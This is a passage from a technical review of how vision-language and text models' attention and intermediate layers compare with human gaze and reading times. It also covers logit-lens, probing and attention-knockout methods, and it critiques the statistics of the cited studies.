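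For BLIP with both image and text, this correlation rose through the layers and peaked near layer 10, at about 0.12. CLIP's image encoder peaked at about 0.07, and BLIP's image encoder stayed below 0.03 throughout. BLIP's image-and-text curve supports the idea that later layers hold more of what people consider relevant. But a correlation of 0.12 corresponds to 1.4% of the variance, so even the best layer groups the segments very differently from people.

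The two peaks, at layer 9 for attention and layer 10 for representations, might still be unrelated. To connect them, Kewenig and colleagues tested whether the segments in which attention matched gaze also contributed most to the representational match. For BLIP's cross-attention, the correlation was 0.164 where the match with gaze grew over the clip and close to zero (−0.041) where it shrank. They write that cross-modal attention aligns with gaze "because it taps into the same high-level semantic regularities" that guide people. These correlations are too weak to support that causal claim, since the first accounts for under 3% of the variance and the second is near zero.

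Layer 9 may have scored highest by chance. Kewenig and colleagues chose the best layer on the same clips that they used to report its score, and the main text gives no test of whether layer 9 differs from layers 8 or 10. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this kind of selection matters. They chose the attention head closest to human gaze on four fifths of their 200 photographs and scored it on the rest, in five rotations. Choosing and scoring on the same photographs would have inflated the correlation by at most 0.003, so BLIP's 0.27 is probably not much too high. It is less certain which candidate is best when their scores are close. For one model and task, Christian and colleagues found the same best head in only three of five rotations, because two heads differed by less than 0.001.

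### Anticipating a word or searching for it

According to the film study's abstract, cross-modal attention "reliably tracked anticipatory human fixations on semantic cues". All the looks came before the target word in the dialogue, but the participants had read that word on the screen before the clip started. Someone who has just read "cake" and then sees a party scene may look at the cake because they are searching for it. In Altmann and Kamide's experiment, listeners could work out that the cake would come next only from the verb "eat".

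One of the example clips fits the search account well. BLIP's attention matched gaze in the segments that showed something relevant to the target word, but the correlation fell to −0.16 in a segment where the object named by the word was out of sight. People would produce this pattern whether they were searching for the object or anticipating it. Showing them the word only after the clip would distinguish the two explanations.

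BLIP received the frames and the dialogue so far, and had to predict a word that the participants already knew. An overlap between its attention and human gaze shows that the frames and dialogue were enough to direct BLIP's attention towards places where people looked, but it isn't evidence that BLIP and the participants were predicting in the same way.

### How far the middle of the picture gets

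People tend to look at the middle of a picture, whatever it shows. Christian and colleagues tested how much of the match between model attention and human gaze this habit could explain. They used a laboratory eye tracker to record 49 people looking at photographs of people, either to describe the scene or to say what someone in it was paying attention to. As a baseline for each photograph, they averaged the fixations on the 199 others, so the baseline map has no information about the photograph itself.

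| Map | Describing the scene | Saying what a person attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixations on other photographs | 94% | 74% |
| Molmo 7B-D, best head | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, best head | 66% | 76% |
| Molmo 7B-D, centre habit removed | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, centre habit removed | 32% | 54% |

The percentages are shares of the average agreement between two people, without squaring. On that scale the baseline beats Qwen3.5 in one task and nearly equals it in the other. BLIP's 84% in the film study lies between the two baseline figures. The materials differ too much for a direct comparison, but 84% is no longer impressive by itself. When Christian and colleagues statistically removed the centre habit from both sides of the comparison, Molmo kept most of its match and Qwen3.5 lost half of its match in the description task. A classic formula for visual salience fell from 92% to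 21% in that task.

To address people's habit of looking at the middle of a picture, Kewenig and colleagues computed information gain, which measures how much better an attention map predicts where people looked than a map of where people look in general. BLIP's cross-attention gained 0.89 bits per fixation, CLIP 0.67 and BLIP's image encoder 0.51, so the habit cannot explain all of the match between attention and gaze. They also cite normalised scanpath saliency as a control, but by the formula they give, it only averages the model's standardised attention at the places people looked, so a map with a bright spot in the middle would score well. They do not report how strongly a centre map would correlate with gaze, which a reader would need to know to judge the 0.27. When a model's map and human gaze disagreed, people and BLIP's cross-attention both favoured the middle while CLIP favoured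 the edges, so part of BLIP's advantage over CLIP could come from this shared preference.

Spearman correlation can also be high for a model that hardly selects anything, because it compares only ranks, which are the same whether a patch gets slightly more weight than its neighbour or a hundred times more. Christian and colleagues trained four small captioning models on the same data. The models that used a recurrent network for text matched gaze best, at 81–89% of human agreement, against 47–74% for those that used a transformer. Yet the recurrent models spread their attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of 195 of 196 patches, whereas human gaze covered about 18 to 26. Kewenig and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding weak weights, but that introduced another choice that affects the result.

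### Does attention cause the agreement?

The film study's title attributes the agreement between people and models to attention, and three further analyses are meant to support this claim.

Kewenig and colleagues compared versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer with versions that use a ResNet, a network that mostly combines neighbouring pixels. Averaged over several cut-offs, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.217 for the three transformers and 0.150 for the three ResNets, though the difference for the largest pair was not quite significant (p = 0.055). They treat the ResNets as models without attention, but Radford and colleagues replaced the last averaging step of CLIP's ResNets with a layer of "transformer-style" attention. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) describes the same design. The comparison is therefore between a full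 stack of attention layers and a single one, in networks that also differ in most other respects.

In another analysis, Kewenig and colleagues changed a CLIP transformer's attention weights, either giving every patch the same weight or shuffling the learned weights among the patches. With its normal weights, the model's scores rose with people's ratings, at a slope of 0.063. Each change lowered the slope by 0.196, making it negative. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it changed all 12 layers at once. Singling out layer 9 or 10 would require changing one layer at a time. The analysis also used CLIP, not BLIP, whose cross-attention best matched human gaze. Finally, a network with disrupted attention in every layer may no longer recognise what is in an image, so its ratings would stop resembling human ones even if human-like attention had never mattered.

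The last analysis found that adding a frame lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by 0.26 bits in FLAVA, 0.24 in BLIP and about 0.17 in LLaMA, a text model with an image adapter. Kewenig and colleagues calculated these figures using the frame with the lowest entropy out of 15, and set any negative result to zero. This method gives a positive result even for useless pictures. If each frame moved the entropy up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.15 bits, the best of 15 independent frames would lower it by 0.26 bits on average, which is FLAVA's figure. Frames from one clip resemble one another, so the actual bias is smaller for the same spread, but we can't tell how much of the drop is real without an average over all frames.

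The paper's perplexity figures are more informative. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so it depends on the words that actually occurred. When the models received the video, perplexity fell from 205.3 to 196.6 in FLAVA and from 510.2 to 484.5 in LLaMA. These are reductions of about 0.06 and 0.07 bits per word, and neither was statistically significant.

### Changing the task while keeping the picture

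A stronger test uses the same picture but changes the task given to people and models. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, used 4,887 photographs with existing eye-tracking data from two groups of ten people. One group had searched each photograph for an object such as a bottle, and the other had studied it for a memory test. Zhang gave matching instructions to the open models Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 and asked them to list the points they would look at.

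Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights. For the search task, these started from the weights of the target word, such as "bottle", on the visual tokens. Zhang subtracted the average weights of the other words in the prompt to remove places that attract attention from every word, and counted heads more heavily if their attention was concentrated on a few places rather than spread out. For the memory task, Zhang used the word "remember" in the same way.

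In the table, "same task" means the correlation with people who had the same task as the model, and "other task" means the correlation with people who had the other task.

| Model and photographs | Model's task | Stated points, same task | Attention, same task | Attention, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, target present | search | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL, target present | memory | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
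| Qwen3-VL, target absent | search | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL, target absent | memory | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4, target present | search | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4, target present | memory | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4, target absent | search | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4, target absent | memory | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In every row, attention matched gaze less well than the stated points did, but it matched the group with the same task better than the other group. A salient object in the photograph cannot explain the better match, because both groups saw it. People's habit of looking at the centre explains at most part of it, since they looked closer to the middle in the memory task than in the search task.

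The photographs without the target are the most interesting because the word "bottle" has no bottle to match. People searched where a bottle would normally be, and the models listed similar places. In Qwen3-VL's attention, though, the effect of the task was small for the search instruction (0.21 against 0.15). This may be because Zhang recorded the weights while the model processed the prompt, before it had written any of its reasoning, whereas the stated points came afterwards. The model often concluded in its reasoning that there was no bottle before it went through likely places, so the relevant attention may have occurred later. The weights of a single word may also be a poor record of what the model has worked out about the scene.

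As in the film study, participants knew what they were looking for. The results show that instructions shift the models' attention in roughly the way they shift human gaze, but these results don't concern upcoming words.

### Where the best match lies in other models

If late-intermediate layers were generally the most human-like, other models should show the same pattern. Zhang chose layers using 54 photographs that the main analysis excluded, so the choice could not inflate the results above. Christian and colleagues searched every head in all 28 layers of Molmo. The table lists the layers that matched gaze best.

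| Model | Task | Layers | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, cross-attention | film clips | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, image encoder | film clips | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Molmo 7B-D | what a person attends to | 10 of 28 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | search | 26–44 of 64 | 0.41–0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | memory | 24 of 64 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 26B | search | 4–12 of 30 | 0.13–0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26B | memory | 29 of 30 | 0.97 |

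The layers that best match human gaze are not at the same depth across models and tasks. Gemma 4 matched gaze best in its early layers for one task and almost at the end for the other. For the memory task, Zhang used a single layer in each model because no broad band of layers matched gaze. Some of the spread may come from differences in method between the rows, or from CLIP's layers doing a different job from the others. But both Gemma 4 results come from the same model and photographs, so differences in either can't explain the gap between them.

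Studies of reading show that the layer whose attention best matches human gaze also depends on the model's design. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) compares attention in text models with the time people spend on each word. The correlation was strongest in the middle and upper layers of models that generate text word by word, but in the first layer of models such as BERT, where every word can draw on every other. BLIP's text component descends from BERT, which is another reason to be careful about applying a rule from GPT-2 to it.

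Training can also match attention to human gaze directly. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) describes a model for first-person video that was trained to attend where the camera wearer looked. Of the ten patches that received the most attention in the final layer, 42% fell within human gaze before this training and 68% after it.

The result that is hardest to reconcile with a link to word prediction comes from models that have no language. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared vision transformers with the gaze of people watching scenes from films and television. They trained some of the models to name the object in a photograph and others with DINO, a method without labels in which a network learns to give similar outputs for different crops of one picture. They treated the point with the most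 attention in each head as the model's "gaze". For the five best heads of each 12-layer DINO model, the distance between this point and typical human gaze was statistically indistinguishable from the distance for adult viewers. The models trained with labels were much further from typical human gaze, although they had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs.

The human-like heads were in the later layers of the DINO models, where they were a minority. About 20% of the heads focused on key points such as the main character's eyes, 60% covered whole figures, and 20% attended mostly to the background. Averaging over heads, as in the film study, would blend all three groups. *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation* (Carrasco, González-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared one DINO model's attention with the gaze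 of 30 people looking at baskets and ginger jars, and also found large differences between heads. Yamamoto and colleagues' models process no words, so attention in late layers can resemble human gaze on film scenes without any prediction of what someone is about to say.

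## Reading predictions out of intermediate layers

Researchers can look for an upcoming word more directly in hidden states than in attention weights. For "the boy will eat the", a researcher can take the vector at the last "the" after each layer and check whether "cake" can already be predicted from it. The vector is a list of several thousand numbers. Methods for turning it into words make different assumptions about how a layer stores information, so two methods can give different results for the same layer.

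### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, skips the remaining layers and feeds an intermediate hidden state straight into the model's output step. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, give a formula that amounts to

$$p_l(w) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U\big)_w$$

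Here $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer. $W_U$ is the model's usual output matrix, with one output vector per vocabulary entry. The resulting scores are called logits.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with output vectors (2, 0) for "cake", (0, 2) for "train" and (1, 1) for "ball". Leaving out the rescaling, the state at "the" might develop like this:

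| Layer | Hidden state | Scores (cake, train, ball) | "cake" | "train" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| middle | (1.5, 0.5) | 3, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| late | (2, 0) | 4, 0, 2 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The surprisal of "cake" falls from 1.58 bits to 0.59 in the middle layer and 0.21 in the late one. Even in this small example, the layer at which the model predicts "cake" depends on the criterion. "Cake" is the most probable word from the middle layer onwards, but its probability passes 0.8 only in the late layer.

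The equal probabilities in the early layer could mean that the state holds nothing about the cake, or that it holds the information in a form the output step can't use, because training fits the output step only to the last layer. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method often gives a meaningful result at earlier layers but isn't guaranteed to.

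The meaning of a lens reading also depends on the token's position. At "the", the output step predicts the next word, as it was trained to do. It was not trained to predict anything at a visual token, yet the lens often gives the name of whatever the patch shows. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) uses these readings to map how highly a word such as "cat" scores at each patch. Such maps show recognition rather than prediction. When the image comes first, the causal mask blocks the later text from affecting the patches, so the cake patches give the same reading whether the boy in the sentence eats the cake or moves it.

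Such maps often work poorly for Qwen2.5-VL. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki got sharper maps by fine-tuning the model with an extra penalty for giving "cat" a low probability on patches that show a cat or a high probability on other patches. So a layer's readability depends partly on training, and a blurred map is weak evidence that a model failed to recognise the cat.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and others published in 2023, adds a correction for each layer before the output step:

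$$p_l(w) = \text{LogitLens}(h_l W_l + b_l)_w$$

Researchers keep the model fixed and fit the square matrix $W_l$ and the vector $b_l$ on ordinary text, so that the result is as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

Suppose the middle layer in the example stores its two numbers in the opposite order, as (0.5, 1.5), and a later layer swaps them back. The logit lens would now give "train" 0.67 and "cake" 0.09. A tuned lens could correct for this by learning a matrix that swaps the two numbers, and it would then give "cake" 0.67 from the same hidden state.

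The logit lens is likely to show a prediction too late, but the correction in a tuned lens may make it show one too early. LLaVA-1.5-7b has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a tuned lens for it would need a matrix of 16.8 million entries at each layer. During fitting, this matrix may learn that foods tend to follow "eat". The lens would then favour "cake" at a layer where the state contains the verb but the model has not yet used it.

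### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe does without the output step. The researcher labels many inputs, for example with the object that a sentence is about to name, and trains a small classifier on the hidden states from one layer:

$$p(y \mid h_l) = \text{softmax}(A_l h_l + c_l)_y$$

$A_l$ has one row for each label $y$. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $c_l$ to maximize the probability of the correct labels, again without changing the model. A probe can detect facts that no single vocabulary entry expresses, such as whether an object is to the left of another. It works only if weighted sums of the hidden state can separate the labels, so it can fail even when the layer contains the information in a more complicated form.

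A successful probe needs further checking because it may be relying on something other than the model's prediction. If "eat" always goes with cakes in the training sentences, a probe can identify the cake perfectly by detecting the verb. Testing it on new sentences with the same pairing would not reveal this, but testing it on pictures where the only edible thing is an apple would.

A second comparison trains the probe on shuffled labels, which shows how well a probe of this size appears to do when there is nothing to find. A third uses the same network with random weights. An untrained network still gives each word its own vector, and a probe can score surprisingly well from word identity alone, so only the trained network's improvement over that score is evidence of something the model learned.

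### LatentLens

The logit lens compares every hidden state with the same fixed set of output vectors. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that visual tokens are better compared with the hidden states of words in the middle of a sentence, because these have also passed through several layers.

1. Run the language model on 2.99 million image captions and store the hidden states of the words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 for each vocabulary entry.
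2. Take a visual token's hidden state $h$ at any layer and compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector $r$, which is $h \cdot r / (\lVert h \rVert \lVert r \rVert)$.
3. Return the words with the most similar vectors, along with the captions they came from.

A patch of a clock tower, for example, was closest to "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks. The visual token and the stored word may come from different layers. The method needs no training, but it assumes that a direction means much the same thing for an image patch as for a word, and that the captions include a suitable match.

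Krojer and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five words fitted the patch and its surroundings, was related to them in meaning, or fitted something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with human raters fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In nine models they built from three language models and three image encoders, about 60–85% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens at nearly every layer. With the logit lens, the share stayed below 25% in the lower layers, but reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 in the models built on OLMo. Across these nine models and six existing ones, an average of 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 24% with the logit lens and 32% with a comparison to the model's input word vectors. A tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

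For an image patch containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are good continuations of the word but poor descriptions of the patch. Neo and colleagues' finding that visual tokens have no meaning when decoded directly through the vocabulary is therefore as much about the vocabulary as about the tokens.

The 68% needs some qualification because caption words mostly name things that people photograph, so they are more likely to fit a patch than entries from the full vocabulary, which includes punctuation and word fragments. Results were also lower for two of the larger existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which averaged only 33–35%. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced this to "hub" neighbours, a few stored vectors that were closest to most visual tokens whatever the image showed. Standardising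 each dimension removed the hubs and raised the results to roughly 50–80% across all layers, so the original finding of interpretable tokens at every layer held for these models only after this correction.

LatentLens also found that visual tokens entering the first layer were often most similar to word representations from layer 8 or 16, perhaps because the image encoder had already done much of the processing. The cake patches may therefore start with the kind of information that the word "cake" acquires only a quarter or half of the way through the model.

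### Stages in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL

Readings from visual tokens do not show at which layer the question or sentence begins to matter. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) investigated this by training linear probes on the last position of the prompt, which both image and text can influence. A probe at each layer was trained to identify the breed of the dog in a photograph, while the prompt always asked whether the image showed an animal and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Yu and Lee then changed the question without retraining the probes, expecting accuracy to fall wherever the hidden state was sensitive to the change.

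In LLaVA-1.5, replacing "show" with "feature" cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, but accuracy recovered in later layers. Replacing "animal" with "plane", which makes the right answer "no", lowered accuracy with no later recovery. With "1" and "0" as the permitted answers, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee infer that layers 12–15 hold the decision and later layers hold the form of the answer.

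| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| combining image and wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| preparing the answer's format | 16–32 | 21–28 |

The reasoning stage runs from 0.38 to 0.47 of the depth in LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.36 to 0.71 in Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-Next, which uses LLaMA 3 as its language model, resembled LLaVA-1.5 despite having different training data and more visual tokens. Yu and Lee conclude that the language model's architecture determines how many layers each stage gets. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison includes only one Qwen model, which was also trained differently.

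The evidence supports the boundaries between groups of layers better than the names given to those groups. The probes predict a dog's breed, which has no bearing on whether the picture shows an animal, so they didn't measure the decision that the "reasoning" layers supposedly contain. Also, when a probe's accuracy falls, the breed may have become harder to recover, or it may still be there in a different direction from the one the probe learned. Training a second set of probes on the reworded question would distinguish these possibilities.

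### Visual and linguistic information by layer

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much of the information about an answer sits with the image and how much with the question. They averaged the hidden states of all visual tokens at a layer into one vector, $X_V$, and those of the question into another, $X_L$. They then divided what the two vectors reveal about the answer $Y$ into four parts:

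$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is shared information, which either vector can supply alone. $U_V$ is available only from the visual positions and $U_L$ only from the question's positions. $S$ is joint information, which requires both vectors. For example, someone can tell that the answer is yes only by knowing both that a car is red and that the question is "Is it red?"

The study covered six kinds of question in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. Information unique to the visual positions was usually highest at layer 0 or 1 and declined over the first ten layers. Between layers 10 and 20 it declined more slowly, and information unique to the question's positions levelled off or dipped, with its low point near layer 13. From about layer 19 the question's part rose steeply. The two models' curves were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. The last layer of LLaVA-1.5 looked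 like this, averaged over the six kinds of question:

| Part | Bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| only at the question's positions | 18.05 | 81% |
| shared | 1.55 | 7% |
| only at the visual positions | 1.40 | 6% |
| joint | 1.28 | 6% |

Wu and colleagues report the first share as about 82%. They put joint information below 2% in their abstract, which doesn't match their own figures. The averages cover a wide range, from 48% at the question's positions when the model had to choose a category to 97% when it had to name an attribute.

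"Linguistic" is a slightly misleading name for the 81%. It refers to information at the question's positions, which by the last layer have had many chances to take in information from the image. Wu and colleagues interpret the pattern as visual evidence that the model gradually translates into language, but one of their results fits this poorly. Blocking the question's access to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6 should have reduced the translated evidence, and with it the question's unique information about relations between objects, but that information rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits.

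The sizes are doubtful too. A total of 22 bits is enough to pick one answer out of four million, far more information than a question with a short list of options allows. The paper describes $Y$ both as a discrete answer and as the model's score for the correct answer, and only a continuous score could carry so many bits. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute values, because the calculation compresses the vectors and then treats them as roughly Gaussian. Averaging all the visual tokens also blurs the objects' locations, which questions about relations depend on. The more credible finding is the order of events, in which the visual part shrinks early and the question's part grows from about layer 19.

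### Early layers and human reading times

None of these studies compares its layers with human data, but Kuribayashi and colleagues did so for 21 text-only models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. Earlier work, which used the last layer, had found that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well than surprisal from small ones. The team therefore computed surprisal at every layer with the logit lens, and for 14 of the models also with the tuned lens.

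Kuribayashi and colleagues compared the models' surprisal with four human measures. Two are fast measures of reading time, gaze duration (how long the eyes stay on a word at first reading) and self-paced reading (how long people take to press a button for the next word). In the slower Maze task, people choose which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. For each measure, the researchers fitted a regression with word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two previous words, then recorded how much the fit improved when they added the current word's surprisal. Higher numbers in the table mean a larger improvement, and each column averages over a fifth of the models' depth.

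| Measure and text | Lens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | logit | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Gaze duration, UCL | logit | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Maze, Natural Stories | logit | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, UCL | logit | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| N400, UCL | tuned | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

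Early layers fit the fast measures, while late layers fit the Maze task. The contrast on Natural Stories is especially useful because people read the same text in both tasks. When internal layers were included, larger models generally fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones.

The results for the N400 are less clear. On the UCL sentences, the first fifth of the layers fitted best with the logit lens, but the last fifth fitted best with the tuned lens. When Kuribayashi and colleagues restricted the analysis to words at the end of a clause or sentence, the last fifth fitted best with both lenses. On other N400 datasets the middle layers fitted best, and on one the first fifth did. The gaze duration results also include an exception, a set of filler sentences on which the last fifth fitted best.

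Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers fit fast reading measures because they use less of the context. Surprisal from these layers resembled that of a simple model that uses only the previous word, and the resemblance faded steadily with depth. People reading quickly may also make limited use of context. If so, an early layer would fit because it predicts badly in a similar way, and the layers would not need to correspond to successive moments in human reading or compute anything the way a reader does. The link between fast measures and early layers also did not clearly hold when the team tried further measures, such as the time spent on a word when returning to it.

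Tsipidi and colleagues followed this up by predicting reading times from the hidden state itself. They used all 2,048 numbers at each of the 24 layers of mGPT, a multilingual text model, and compared these predictions with those from surprisal. For how long the eyes first rest on a word in the English Provo texts, the state at layer 2 lowered the squared error by 17.9, while surprisal lowered it by 2.3. For total reading time, which includes rereading, surprisal lowered the error more (by 291, against 198 for the state). This pattern did not hold in a second English dataset, where the state at layer 3 did better for total reading time too (915, against 605 for surprisal), or in Greek, where surprisal did better even for gaze duration. Results also varied a great deal between the parts of the data used as test sets.

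Surprisal from the logit lens mostly predicted reading times best in mGPT's last layers, while the full states did so in the early ones. The early states evidently contain information related to reading times that the output step doesn't turn into a good word prediction. This information may be fairly simple, such as which word is on the page. Tsipidi and colleagues retrained their regressions on shuffled reading times and got higher errors, so the relationship isn't noise. They lacked the computing power to repeat the analysis with untrained models, a control that would show how much of the early-layer advantage comes from word identity alone.

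### Evidence that is present but not used

Errors are a good place to look for information that is present but not used. If a model calls a red traffic light green, either its visual tokens lack evidence for red or the model fails to use the evidence they contain.

In *ENCODED BUT UNUSED*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used a probe called VELens to estimate how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. For a yellow car, VELens applies the logit lens to each visual token inside a human-drawn box around the car. It records the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow", so the score is 0.8 if eight of ten do. Averaging over the box gives one score per layer, and a logistic regression combines these scores to classify the evidence for yellow as present or absent. Another probe checks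 whether the model's states distinguish the car from the rest of the picture.

On objects with known attributes, the best version of VELens distinguished correct values from incorrect ones with an AUC between 0.87 and 0.97. AUC is the chance that a correct case scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Veikherman and colleagues also left one value, such as a colour, out of training and found that a version of VELens shared across values transferred to the missing value better than the alternatives they tried. Probes based on attention weights were nearly perfect at locating the object (1.00 in LLaVA and 0.96 in Qwen) but much worse at identifying its attributes (0.69–0.83).

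The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can be wrong in both directions, the team also derived bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and $m$ the share in which the probe misses it. Then

$$m = P(\text{miss} \mid \text{present})\,\mu + P(\text{miss} \mid \text{absent})\,(1-\mu) \;\ge\; P(\text{miss} \mid \text{absent})\,(1-\mu)$$

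Nobody can observe how often the probe misses evidence that really is absent, so Veikherman and colleagues replaced this rate with one they could measure. They added noise to the object in each photograph, enough to weaken the evidence while leaving the right answer recognisable, and counted how often the probe then missed it. With $m_-$ for that share, and on the assumption that the unobservable rate is at least as high,

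$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

For LLaVA, $m$ is 0.156 and the published lower bound is 77.5%, which implies that $m_-$ is about 0.69. Qwen's lower bound is 61.0%. A matching upper bound uses photographs in which everything except the object is blurred, but the blurring helped the probe so little that the upper bound is less informative.

The assumption is plausible but may not hold. A noisy but recognisable object still provides some evidence, so a probe should report finding nothing less often than when there is no evidence. However, VELens learned from labels and may rely on associations such as grass being green. These cues are intact in the original photographs, so the probe could report evidence for green when the visual tokens don't contain it, whereas noise weakens the cues along with everything else. If the probe correctly found nothing in only 40% of the cases without evidence,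 LLaVA's lower bound would drop from 77.5% to 61%. That would still be most of the errors, but the bound shouldn't be called "conservative" when it depends on an untestable rate. The annotators' box also gives the probe an advantage, because the model has to find the car by itself.

No single layer was best for reading the evidence. In Qwen, evidence for materials was already strong in early layers, while evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for objects grew more gradually. VELens readings generally improved towards the upper layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise 80 kinds of object from visual tokens and found the opposite trend, with accuracy declining in the middle-to-late layers. Both results can be right, because VELens depends on the output step, which suits late layers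 best, and a linear probe does not use that step.

To test whether the model could use the evidence it had left unused, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every text position to the object's visual tokens in all layers at once. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected the evidence and 12% of those in which they had not, but it also made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates suggests that VELens separates two kinds of error to some extent. Still, about three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained despite the added attention.

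## Testing which layers an answer depends on

Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to an object, and some wrong answers became right. Interventions like this, which change the model's states instead of only reading them, test whether the model uses information. If removing information from a layer leaves the answer the same, the model didn't need it there, at least for that input. If the answer changes, something about the layer mattered, though it may not be what the researcher meant to remove.

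### Attention knockout

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so blocking it between chosen positions stops information from passing directly between them. Zhang and colleagues took this method, attention knockout, from research on text models. Suppose a model is given the picture of the boy, the cake and the train, and gives "cake" a probability of 0.80 after "the boy will eat the".

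1. Choose source positions, which hold the information, and target positions, which will lose access to it. Here the source is the cake patches and the target is the last "the".
2. Choose a window of neighbouring layers. In every head of those layers, set the target's scores for the source to minus infinity, so that the attention weights become 0.
3. Run the same input again and record the new probability of "cake".
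4. Divide the change by the old probability. A fall from 0.80 to 0.20 is −75%.
5. Move the window along by one layer and repeat.

With $S$ for the source and $T$ for the target, step 2 extends the causal mask:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fall from 0.04 to 0.01 is also −75%, but it is much less likely to change the model's answer.

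Knocking out a source also raises the weights on the remaining tokens, because the weights must still add up to 1. In the three-token example worked out earlier, "the" gave weights of 0.67 to the cake, 0.24 to the train and 0.09 to itself. Blocking the cake raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The output moves from (2.09, 0.58) to (0.27, 1.73), whereas setting the cake's value to zero gave (0.09, 0.58). Removing the cake and tripling the weight on the train could each affect the answer.

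The width of the window limits how precisely the method can locate a layer. Zhang and colleagues used a window of nine layers, which is 23% of a 40-layer model, so a drop plotted at layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6–14 and can't be attributed to any one of them. A narrower window is more precise but can miss an effect, because neighbouring layers may pass on the same information. When Zhang and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 15 layers on one type of question, the order of events stayed the same, but wider windows gave larger drops and gradually merged two separate drops into one. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses groups of four layers. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocks every layer of several video models at once, much as Kewenig and colleagues altered every layer of CLIP. Intervening on every layer can show that a route matters, but not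 at which layers.

### From image to question to answer

Zhang and colleagues tested the 7b and 13b versions of LLaVA-1.5 and two newer related models, Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b and LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b, on 5,525 questions about photographs from the GQA dataset. Three of the six question types offer a choice between two attributes, categories or relations, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The other three ask what two objects have in common, whether either of two things is present, and where in the picture an object is. The image came before the question, and the model predicted its answer at the last position.

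The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers. The layer numbers mark the centre of the window.

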